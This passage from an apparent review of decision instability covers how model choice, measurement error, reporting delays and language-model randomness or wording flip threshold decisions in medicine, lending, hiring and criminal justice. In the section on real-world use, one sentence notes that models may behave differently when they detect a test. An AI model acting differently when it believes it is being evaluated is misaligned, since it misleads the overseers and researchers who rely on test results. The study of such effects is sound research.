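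The English study by Pate and colleagues avoids these problems because all its models predicted the same outcome for the same patients over the same ten years, using the same 10% threshold. The wide range of risks near the threshold is therefore evidence that predicted risk depends on the choice of model, although a large part of that range is due to calendar year.

Pate and colleagues estimated that switching from the simplest model to the most complete one could change statin eligibility for 3.8 million people. In the abstract, they describe these people as becoming eligible, but in the methods section they describe patients moving from above the threshold to below it. Losing eligibility makes more sense, because a model that leaves out the decline in heart disease will overestimate the risk of today's patients. Many of the 3.8 million changes would then be corrections rather than arbitrary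 flips.

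## Experiments on decisions made by language models

The models in the earlier sections turn a record into a score, and someone then compares the score with a threshold. A language model reads text, such as a patient's message or a job application, and writes its decision or advice as text. Suppose a hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a loan, and an assistant built on a language model recommends approval. That recommendation could flip in three ways while her finances stay the same:

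- **Another run:** the bank submits the same file again and gets a different answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.
- **Other wording:** she describes the same income in different words, or makes a typing error.
- **An irrelevant fact:** she mentions her dog.

Two accurate descriptions of an applicant's finances are like two equally defensible measurements, so a decision that depends on which one she happened to write is arbitrary.

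### Thresholds that nobody set

A language model may decide without anyone having stated a threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out the thresholds implied by models' advice on emergency care. They asked each model how likely a patient in a written case was to need emergency care, and in a separate query what the patient should do. From the two answers they inferred how many unnecessary referrals the model treats as equal to one missed emergency. If that number is R, the model should send the patient to the emergency department when

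probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + R)

An R of 10 gives a threshold of 9%, and an R of 3 gives 25%. Two models with these thresholds could both estimate that a patient has a 15% chance of an emergency and still give opposite advice.

Across 1,248 versions of the cases, R varied widely between GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. It also shifted when the researchers changed only the reasoning level, which controls how much a model works through before answering. In the main analysis, the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, all ranked emergencies above other cases very well (0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect). A hospital that switched models could therefore move its threshold without anyone deciding to, and the resulting changes would be flips. Stating R in the instructions helps. GPT-5.4 followed the requested value closely, while the Claude models moved toward it but not far enough.

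### The same text, run again

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score and then draws one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how strongly. In a test of mortgage decisions, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) measures a model's confidence as the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. This difference works as a margin. If the model answers with a single token, and m is the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny", then

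chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

where T is the temperature. As with measurement noise, only the ratio of margin to noise matters. With m = 1 and T = 1, the model approves 73% of the time, and two runs disagree 39% of the time. At T = 0.2, they disagree only 1.3% of the time. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score.

Some variation still remains because computers round, so the order of additions can change the last digit. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001. Servers process several users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. Even if the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, the answer can depend on which batch a request lands in (*The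 Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical variation matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1.

Users can't always choose the temperature. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) compared eight leading models at their providers' default settings because the services offered no common temperature control. The formula also applies only when a model answers directly. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one different token early on can lead to a different argument.

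Decisions flip between runs mostly in close cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was about 14%, but the median was only 4 to 6%, and about three in ten tasks had no flips at all. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how close each case was directly, using Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer. When Jev graded chemistry answers five times, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

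The strongest models tested on repeated runs are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), each model graded AI agents' research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Opus 5.5. Whenever the four grades were not all the same, at least half of the possible pairs of runs disagreed, so the pairwise flip rate must be at least about 7% for GPT-6 Astra and 21% for Opus 5.5. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, so a single changed answer could change the grade. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the individual criteria, but its changes seem to have fallen more often on the criteria that decided the outcome. A hospital or bank that combines many yes-or-no answers in this way could have the same problem.

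Other tasks gave steadier results:

- **Exams:** Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart, and *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that none crossed a grade boundary. With so few exams, a true flip rate as high as 18% would still produce no flips about one time in 20.
- **Medical questions:** *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 13 models three times on up to 1,273 questions. Depending on the model, all three answers matched on 92 to 100% of them.
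- **Healthcare judgments:** *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations for ratings, such as how responsible a patient was, ten times each. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84% of runs, depending on the question. The scales had five or seven points, so many of the differences may have been small.

### The same facts in other words

Most tests of prompt wording use weaker models. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 Nano and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all at temperature zero. It used 100 items from each of three tasks: answering questions about biomedical research, answering medical exam questions, and judging whether a tweet supports COVID-19 vaccines.

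When the researchers replaced medical terms with everyday words, average accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy stayed at 66.0%, but the model got two fewer research questions right, one more exam question and one more tweet, so at least four of its 300 answers changed. The number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure.

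Tone can matter as well as vocabulary. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues rewrote medical cases to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Physicians and five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The full benchmark has 6,232 scenarios.

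A rewrite could accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. Accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so at least that share of each model's decisions must have flipped. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence of their consistency, because the selection kept only cases on which their majority was stable.

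The highest flip rates come from job applications. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations. They rewrote each résumé with padding, as paragraphs instead of bullet points, in polished AI prose, and with layout damage like that caused by extracting text from a file. Small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked which of two candidates scored higher. Changing the presentation changed the result in between 28.5 and 45.6% of these comparisons.

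The study's design raises these figures. It counts a change from a tie to a slight preference as a flip, and one in five comparisons was between candidates whom the researchers had made equally qualified, so any preference between them was already arbitrary. Chen and Xiao also do not report how often the models change their scores for an unchanged résumé. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results cannot be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

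The order of the candidates is another difference that should not affect a decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés. The order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose, while names suggesting race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of the applicant's name, but being listed first helped candidates as much as any measured demographic difference.

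Verdicts can also depend on the language the rules are written in. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support dialogues. Claude Sonnet 5.5's verdicts were almost the same across three runs, with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But agreement between models from different companies averaged 0.71 with the rules in English and only 0.55 with the same rules in Korean. Many people would therefore get a different verdict from another company's model, and more would if the rules were in Korean.

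### Added facts that should not matter

Zhao and Yang also added a false health claim to each question, with a note that the evidence did not support it. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Flip rates ranged from about 5% for Llama on one task to 38% for Mistral on another. (The abstract gives 9% as the lowest figure.)

Models with similar flip rates lost different amounts of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8.0. This can happen because corrections offset new mistakes, and changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect accuracy.

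More capable models changed fewer decisions in a broader test. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and sentencing, and varied the names, credentials or phrasing. They tested each model on about 300 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3% of its decisions, GPT-5.2 changed 3.7%, and Qwen3-32B changed 7.7%. The researchers estimate that changing only punctuation or a single synonym flips about 5% of decisions. That estimate cannot apply to every model, since Opus 4.6 changed its decisions less often than that even when the edits were larger.

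Some of the "irrelevant" details are arguably relevant. The highest flip rate, 22.6%, was for investment recommendations when the source of an analysis changed, for example from a leading bank's top analyst to an amateur's blog. A careful human investor might also trust the analyst more.

Scoring psychiatric risk is a harder task because no simple rule gives the right answer. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, created 50 synthetic patients, each with 15 relevant facts, and had four models score each patient's risk of hospitalization. They then added irrelevant facts, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time up to 50. They used four versions of the instructions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

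The researchers measured how far a patient's average score moved from its starting value, in either direction. The largest movement came with the first five added facts, and they take this as a sign that even a little irrelevant information matters. But random variation between runs would produce the same pattern. The measured change is zero before any facts are added, and every later measurement compares two averages of five runs, which differ by about half of one run's standard deviation even if the added facts have no effect.

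Whether the scores kept moving as more facts were added is better evidence. By the paper's corrected standard for significance, they did under all four versions of the instructions for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the added facts, such as exercise and relationship status, may be relevant to mental health. The study had no threshold for admission, so it reports no flip rate.

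Decisions with explicit rules were much more stable. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models, ranging from Llama-3-8B to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one case, the lender required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672. The researchers added either an emotional story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, and the correct decision was the same with either.

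The answers differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%. The flips went almost equally in both directions, and the approval rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The temperature was 0.7, so ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the flips. A second experiment, with six of the models at a temperature of zero, also found almost no effect on approvals.

This stability probably depends on how clear the rules are. When the researchers altered the facts enough to change the correct decision, the models nearly always changed their decisions to match in the loan and triage cases. In two grade appeals that required judging a student's documents, they did so only 44% and 55% of the time.

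### Repeatable and still arbitrary

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores still depend on the wording. Suppose the loan applicant's letter gives "approve" a margin of 1, and an equally accurate letter would give it a margin of −0.5. At a temperature of 1, switching from the first letter to the second lowers her chance of approval from 73% to 38%. At a temperature of zero, she always gets the loan with the first letter and never with the second. The bank would get the same decision each time it reran the letter she sent, and it could not tell from its records that the outcome depended on her wording.

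Running the model several times and taking the majority answer has the same limitation. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with three runs per case, and the models still changed their advice when the tone changed. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern when models select genes for further study. The models often gave nearly the same list on every run, but the lists agreed poorly with a statistical reference, and small changes in the instructions altered them.

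A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 questions about contracts, with 12 responses to each. The model gave the same answer all 12 times to 25 questions, and four of those answers were wrong. In *ALLMTS*, a study of telephone triage, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the right level of care in only 47% of 566 synthetic cases when asked directly. Repeated runs showed that these errors were systematic. Accuracy rose to 95% when the model only answered questions from a nursing guideline and a fixed rule turned the answers into a recommendation. The test cases favoured this method because the researchers' partners had written each one to test a single question in that guideline.

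### How close the tests come to real use

Most of these cases are synthetic, and short invented cases leave out much of the mess in real files, such as missing pages and contradictory notes. Multiple-choice tasks probably also hide some variation. Bagal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 name the main themes in 1,000 real customer comments in its own words. On average, fewer than a quarter of the themes matched between two runs. A language model that summarises a patient's history for a doctor has similar freedom in what it includes.

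Researchers usually query models through an API, while a nurse or recruiter may use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Thinking was less repeatable in the chatbot. On one set of common-sense questions, its test-retest reliability was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chatbot. The Claude models differed little between the two. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the models Vohra and Ravikiran studied almost always recognised obvious tests.

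None of these experiments includes a person who reviews the model's advice before acting on it. There also seems to be no published flip rate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on patient messages, loan files or job applications with realistic noise. The low rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to irrelevant details, but Opus 5.5, a very capable model, often changed its overall verdict when it repeated a grading.

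## Errors and delays in the records of systems in use

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the size of the errors. Other researchers start from errors found in the records of a working system. They score the original record, correct only the wrong entry, and score the record again with the same formula. If the threshold lies between the two scores and the decision followed the score, the error flipped the decision.

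Rescoring uses real errors, so it needs no assumptions about their frequency, size or direction. It also includes blunders that no coefficient of variation describes, such as another person's debt in a credit file. But people can only correct errors they notice, so these studies mostly cover errors that a borrower, a doctor or a laboratory had a reason and a way to find.

### Mistakes in credit reports

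Three national credit bureaus in the US keep files on about 200 million people, using records from some 30,000 lenders, collection agencies and public bodies. Most lenders rely on FICO scores, which summarise such a file as a number from 300 to 850. For the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit* (2012), 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports by phone with a trained helper. Most had three reports, one from each bureau, for a total of 2,968.

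The researchers first saved a copy of each report, called the frozen file. When a participant found a possible error, the helper wrote a dispute letter for the participant to send to the bureau. At least eight weeks later, the researchers drew a new report to see what the bureau had changed. FICO analysts made only those changes in the frozen file and recalculated the score, so new payments and balances since the first report did not affect it.

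Suppose a woman has a credit score of 684 because a bureau put a stranger's unpaid bill in her file. The bureau removes the bill, and her score rises to 694. FICO published typical car-loan rates for score tiers with cutoffs at 590, 620, 660, 690 and 720, so the correction moves her into a better tier. In May 2012, the rate on a five-year loan might be as low as 3.7% a year in the top tier and as high as 17.3% for scores from 500 to 589.

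| Result | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed an entry that could affect the score | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed at least one disputed entry | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score moved to a better car-loan tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

The 5.2% figure includes everyone with at least one report that moved to a better tier. For a lender that looks at one report chosen at random, the flip rate is closer to 2.2%. With three thresholds instead of five, the 5.2% falls to 3.7%.

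No report moved to a worse tier, and only 16 of the 211 changed scores went down. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. Participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them, and the Commission says it cannot estimate how many people benefit from errors. If favourable errors were equally common, the total flip rate would be roughly double. The study also could not detect cases where a bureau sends a lender a report on the wrong person, because participants reviewed only their own reports.

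A changed entry was not necessarily wrong. If the lender that supplied an entry fails to confirm it in time, the bureau has to change or delete it, so some accurate entries probably disappeared. But the bureaus also rejected every dispute from 56 participants, some of whom may have been right. If all the disputed entries had been wrong, scores would have changed on 363 reports instead of 211.

The count also depends on how much help people have. The Commission compares its results with those of a 2011 study that PERC, a consulting group, conducted with funding from the credit reporting industry. PERC's participants checked their reports without help and disputed entries on 12.7% of them, compared with 19.3% in the Commission's study. Only 0.51% of PERC's reports moved to a different tier, about a quarter of the Commission's figure, although PERC used a different score and tiers.

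Both studies counted changes of tier, but an industry study from 1992 counted changes in lenders' decisions. Of the people refused credit, 8% asked for a copy of their report, and 3% of those got the refusal reversed after a dispute. That is 0.24% of all refusals, but the true share of refusals due to errors is probably higher, because the other 92% did not ask for their report.

A lending decision can be arbitrary even if every entry in the applicant's credit files is correct. In 2002 the Consumer Federation of America and an industry association compared the scores that mortgage lenders received from different bureaus for the same person. The highest and lowest scores were at least 50 points apart in 29% of files and at least 100 points apart in 4%. Lenders report to the bureaus voluntarily, so one bureau may have more information than another. For someone near a threshold, the decision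 can depend on which bureau the lender asks.

### A wrong date at Equifax

In a more recent case, a software error caused some scoring models at Equifax, one of the three bureaus, to use a fixed date instead of the current one for three weeks in 2022, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The length of a person's credit history affects the score, so a wrong date can change the score even when every entry in the file is correct.

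The CFPB (2025), the US regulator for consumer finance, found that Equifax had sent lenders inaccurate scores because of "test code" on a live scoring server. It ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for this and for mishandling consumers' disputes.

Estimates of how many people the fault affected vary widely. CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Equifax to Pay $15 Million Fine for Improper Investigations* puts the number with miscalculated scores at several hundred thousand. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that some scores fell by more than 20 points and that a $100 million settlement, in which Equifax denies wrongdoing, may cover about 4 million people. The two figures may differ because a settlement can include people whose scores barely changed.

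The number of changed decisions is even less clear. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Equifax Says Consumer Credit Scores Changed in Computer Error* (2022), Equifax said that most scores did not shift and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. Equifax had an interest in a low figure. It could recompute the scores, but an exact count of changed decisions would also need lenders' records, because each lender sets its own thresholds.

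### A creatinine test and 251,637 liver scores

Kaya and colleagues corrected a whole archive of MELD scores for the error that bilirubin's colour causes in the Jaffé creatinine test, whereas people in the credit study found errors one at a time. In recent quality programmes, 68% of German laboratories and 62% of American ones still used the Jaffé test.

To measure the error, the researchers dissolved weighed amounts of creatinine and bilirubin in a fluid without blood serum. Eleven levels of creatinine and 36 of bilirubin gave 396 combinations, each with a known true creatinine. They prepared the full set three times, measured every sample in duplicate, and fitted a formula to the results:

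true creatinine ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0120 × B + 0.00025 × B² + 1.0390 × C − 0.0294 × C²

C is the Jaffé reading and B is the measured bilirubin, both in mg/dL. For a reading of 2.0, the formula gives 1.95 if bilirubin is 2, which lowers MELD by 0.25 points. If bilirubin is 20, it gives 1.83, which lowers MELD by 0.84 points.

Bilirubin accounts for only part of the correction, since the formula reduces a reading of 3.0 to 2.86 even when there is no bilirubin. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not fully separate the effect of bilirubin from other faults of the method.

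They then checked the formula on 32 patient samples against a reference method that separates creatinine from other substances and identifies it by mass. The Jaffé readings were 7.2% too high, plus a constant 0.06 mg/dL. The formula cut the percentage error to 0.3% but left the constant error almost unchanged, and it reduced the scatter of individual errors by only about 10%. The correction therefore works well for the average of many patients but much less well for an individual patient.

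Kaya and colleagues applied the formula to 20,359 scores from 1,375 patients at a German hospital and 251,637 scores from 20,444 patients at 12 American transplant centres that had confirmed using the Jaffé method. The correction changed 8.8% of the German scores and 12.1% of the American ones, by at most two points.

Most of the scores that changed went down, so they had been too high. According to the paper's text, fewer than 1% of scores rose under the original MELD formula, all of them below 20 points. One figure caption reverses this for the American data, with 14.9% of scores rising and 0.8% falling. The caption is very probably wrong, because its two figures add up to more than the 12.1% total, the correction lowered average creatinine in the American data from 1.66 to 1.54 mg/dL, and 11.1% of surviving patients' scores fell by at least one point.

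The researchers also applied the formula to an artificial grid in which every combination of creatinine and bilirubin was equally common, and 50.4% of MELD scores fell by at least one point. Real patients seldom have the extreme values that fill much of the grid, and many have creatinine below the formula's floor of 1.0. Relying on the grid alone would have overstated the problem about fourfold.

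The 12.1% is a share of scores, not of patients or decisions. If 4% of patients fall within each one-point band, as in the earlier example, one-point changes to 12.1% of scores would move about 0.5% of patients across any single threshold. But in a ranking, any lost point can put a patient behind someone else. The archive begins in 1990, but American transplant centres did not use MELD to allocate livers until 2002, so some of these scores never affected a decision.

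The formula may not fit all 12 centres, because it comes from one manufacturer's test on one type of analyser. Kaya and colleagues cite an experiment with other equipment in which bilirubin made creatinine readings too low, not too high, at levels up to 2 mg/dL.

Laboratories can disagree by more than two MELD points. *Different methods of creatinine measurement significantly affect MELD scores* compared several creatinine tests on 403 samples and found differences of up to 7 points when bilirubin was very high. Clotting test results also vary. Zou and colleagues report that results for patients with chronic liver disease can differ by about 0.7 INR units between test chemicals. For example, an INR of 2.5 instead of 1.8 raises MELD by 3.7 points. Calibrating the test specifically for liver patients reduces these differences, but at INRs above 2.0 they are still 8 to 12%, or roughly one MELD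 point.

### Transplants and survival after the correction

If the original scores were too high, patients whose scores fell should have been less ill than others with the same original score. Some results fit this. Among American patients with scores from 16 to 25, those whose scores fell were less likely to die on the waiting list. Among German patients who died, those whose scores fell lived an average of 58 of the 90 days after the test, compared with 44 for those whose scores stayed the same.

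The American data do not show the same difference in survival time over 90 days, with averages of 66.9 and 66.1 days. Both comparisons also include only people who died. Across all patients, the score fell more often among those who died. In the American data, it fell in 40.3% of cases among patients who died and 11.1% among survivors, probably because very ill patients have more bilirubin and creatinine, and therefore larger corrections.

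The transplant results are harder to interpret. In data from 2023 to 2025, American patients with MELD scores above 25 received transplants at a 22% lower rate if the correction reduced their score. The rate was 45% lower for patients with scores of 15 or less on MELD 3.0. Kaya and colleagues take these differences as a sign that inflated scores affect access to transplants.

But transplant centres allocated those livers by the original scores, so an inflated score should have helped these patients, or at least not held them back compared with others in the same band. More plausibly, people with high creatinine and bilirubin differ in other ways, such as kidney failure or fitness for surgery. The study shows that many scores would change, but not who would have received a liver if every centre had used a better test. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the allocation of each liver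 with corrected scores for everyone on the list.

### Wrong entries in Leipzig

In 2012, inspectors found serious violations at 4 of 46 German transplant centres, including false reports of dialysis and tampering with blood samples. University Hospital Leipzig responded by having laboratory doctors check every MELD score before it went to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several other European countries. In *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* (2021), Hunold, Berg and colleagues reviewed the first 7,270 scores, from 1,494 patients.

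The doctors compared each result with the patient's earlier results and other blood tests, and called the ward if something did not fit. They stopped 193 scores, or 2.7%. After investigating, they could supply a valid score for 48 of these, but the other 145 never went to Eurotransplant. They found no deliberate misreporting.

The largest errors concerned the dialysis rule, which sets creatinine to 4. In 30 cases, the request wrongly recorded that the patient qualified. In 22 of these, someone had made a mistake when ordering the test, and in the other 8 the patient had received dialysis but not enough to meet the rule. Correcting the entry lowered the median score from 33 to 22.5. In four other cases, the request wrongly recorded no dialysis.

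These mistakes were far larger than laboratory measurement noise, but they affected only 0.4% of requests. If 4% of patients had each score, the mistakes would move about 0.2% of patients across a given threshold, compared with 2.4% for the noise in the earlier MELD example. Measurement noise therefore changes far more decisions, but a wrong dialysis entry can put one patient ahead of everyone with a score between 22 and 33.

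Most of the other problems arose before the analysis. In 56 cases, the tube was missing, was the wrong kind or did not match its label. In seven, the blood came from the wrong patient, and in 24, a blood thinner had changed the INR. A simulation that adds a few percent of noise to each test would include none of these problems.

The checks work best on large errors. Hunold and colleagues say that laboratory results alone cannot rule out that a blood thinner has slightly raised the INR. A swap between two patients with similar results would also look normal, and comparison with earlier results cannot reveal a systematic error present from the start. The 2.7% includes only scores that looked wrong to a careful laboratory, so the true share of wrong scores must be higher.

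### Criminal records and COMPAS

The COMPAS records in the retraining experiments are named after a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that US courts and parole boards use. The score draws on 137 questionnaire items, and its formula is secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for signs of wrong inputs in data from Broward County, Florida, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018).

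If each of the 137 items had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the average questionnaire would contain 1.4 wrong entries, and about 75% of people would have at least one. Rudin and colleagues suggest that almost everyone's questionnaire could contain several at that error rate, which is somewhat too pessimistic. Many of the wrong entries would hardly affect the score.

Some mistakes have had serious consequences. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after officials entered wrong information in his COMPAS form, and he noticed the mistake only afterwards. Rudin and colleagues write that the wrong score cost him parole, but also that he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, outsiders can confirm the input error but not a flip. FICO's formula is also secret, but in the credit study FICO's own analysts rescored the corrected files. In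 California, someone filling in a different, much simpler score entered a defendant's criminal history as far shorter than it was. The court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander.

To find more cases, Rudin and colleagues tried to work out parts of the formula. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. These lowest scores formed a smooth curve, and fewer than ten people for each type of score fell clearly below it, so the recorded ages seem accurate.

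Criminal history did not fit nearly as well. Several people had long or serious records and still received a score of 1, the lowest of ten levels. One had been charged with or convicted of crimes including cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. According to the company's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that such low scores should be impossible unless someone entered the history wrongly or left it out.

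That conclusion is too strong. In the researchers' reconstruction, a 50-year-old with no criminal record starts about 1.8 points below a 20-year-old with none on the underlying scale for violent crime. If the formula gives criminal history little weight, an older person could have a long record and still be in the lowest group. The researchers mention this possibility elsewhere in the paper, and also that their data might be wrong. They had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use, so they could not recompute anyone's score.

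Some surprising scores are correct. COMPAS does not use the current charge, so a person charged with kidnapping can receive a 1 if they have no earlier crimes.

The method also cannot detect scores that are too high, because a high score for a person with a short record could come from an error or from a questionnaire answer that the researchers never saw. The possible errors they found were therefore all in the defendant's favour, whereas borrowers in the credit study reported mainly errors that hurt them. Neither study can show whether errors more often help or hurt people.

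### Records that arrive late

How many people a reporting lag affects depends on how often something changes and how long the change takes to appear:

share of people with an outdated record ≈ changes per person per month × lag in months

Suppose courts dismiss charges against 2% of a group each month, and the parole board's database takes three weeks (0.7 months) to show each dismissal. On any given day, about 1.4% of the group have an outdated record. If the dismissed charge changes the decision for one in five of them, the flip rate is about 0.3%.

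The rate is higher when the change prompts the decision. A man who pays off his credit card to qualify for a mortgage will probably apply soon afterwards, when his file is most likely to be out of date. If his card company reports to the bureaus once a month, the balance in his file is two weeks old on average and can be up to a month old.

The Federal Trade Commission's study excludes errors caused by reporting lag. Its helpers did not count a wrong balance as an error if normal monthly reporting could explain it, and the frozen file removed the effect of later updates. Any flips due to lag would therefore add to its 5.2%. The report cites an earlier Federal Reserve study of credit files from 1999, in which about 8% of accounts still showed a debt although the lender was no longer reporting on them. Corrections also take time, because a bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute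 and up to 45 if the consumer sends more information.

In transplantation, a patient's MELD score determines how old the blood test behind it may be. Kaya and colleagues give limits of 90 days for scores from 10 to 15 and 30 days for scores from 16 to 20. If a patient's creatinine rises from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/dL in the month after a test, the true score rises by 3.9 points, but the patient is still ranked by the old score until the hospital submits new results. A measurement error that raises a score from 15 to 16 also shortens the time until the next required test from 90 days to 30.

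Old values can also replace new ones when a test fails. In Leipzig, the blood of 21 very ill patients did not clot within the time limit, so the laboratory could not calculate an INR. Eurotransplant's advisory committee accepted only the last measurable INR, which gave a lower MELD score than the highest value on the laboratory's scale would have. Thirteen of the 21 patients died, half of them within about two days of the failed test. Hunold and colleagues do not say whether any of them would have received a liver in time with a higher score.

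Delays before court outcomes reach a risk score matter in the same way, but the COMPAS analysis cannot separate late entries from mistyped ones. A score calculated before a conviction reached the database would look just like one of the suspiciously low scores in Broward County. A score can also leave out a prisoner's progress because the last assessment is out of date, as in the Catalan example.

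In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025), Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues examined when the race or ethnicity of 5.3 million patients at more than 1,000 American primary care practices first appeared in a shared registry. For over 73% of patients it appeared late, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. Some clinics may have had the information earlier, because the researchers measured when it reached the registry, not when patients gave it.

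The study measured the effect on fairness audits, not on decisions about patients. An audit of the first quarter of 2018, done right after the quarter ended, would have had to leave out 41% of patients and would have underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had an HbA1c test by 5.6 percentage points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates for racial groups were wrong by more than 10 points.

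Patients whose data arrived late were older, visited more often and had higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure than those whose data arrived on time. If test results and diagnoses arrive late for the same kinds of patients, delays will flip decisions most often for people who are already ill, and a simulation that delayed records at random would miss this pattern.

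## Whether unstable scores change what people decide

Most of the flip rates so far assume that the decision follows the score. When a person decides, a flipped score matters only if that person would have decided differently after seeing the other score. Suppose errors move 3% of patients across a threshold, and the new score changes the doctor's decision for one in ten of them. Then 0.3% of decisions flip:

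share of decisions that flip = share of scores that cross the threshold × share of those crossings that change the decision

The last term, the pass-through, depends on how an organisation uses its scores. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes arrangements in which staff get no score, a score alone, or a score with a recommendation, and others in which a rule dictates the outcome. Under a rule, the pass-through is 100%. For example, *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2022) studies a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no judge to notice if a clerk had entered the wrong offence.

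### The admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Hansol Lee and three colleagues, is the most direct test of whether unstable scores change people's decisions. It covers 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict admission from the same facts about each applicant, Model 1 on one earlier year of applications and Model 2 on two. On applications outside the training data, Model 1 ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 87.8%.

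Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 marks the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%, and these scores differed by about two points on average. A random draw determined which model's score the officers saw for each applicant, and they did not know which model it came from.

Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of showing the higher score is 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. The researchers conclude that the choice of model had little influence on admissions.

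That conclusion is probably right for large effects, but the interval is wider than it looks, because so few applicants get in that an extra 1.1 percentage points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The estimate is also a net effect, so if a low score made an officer read one file more carefully and admit the applicant, that change would cancel out another applicant's change from admission to rejection.

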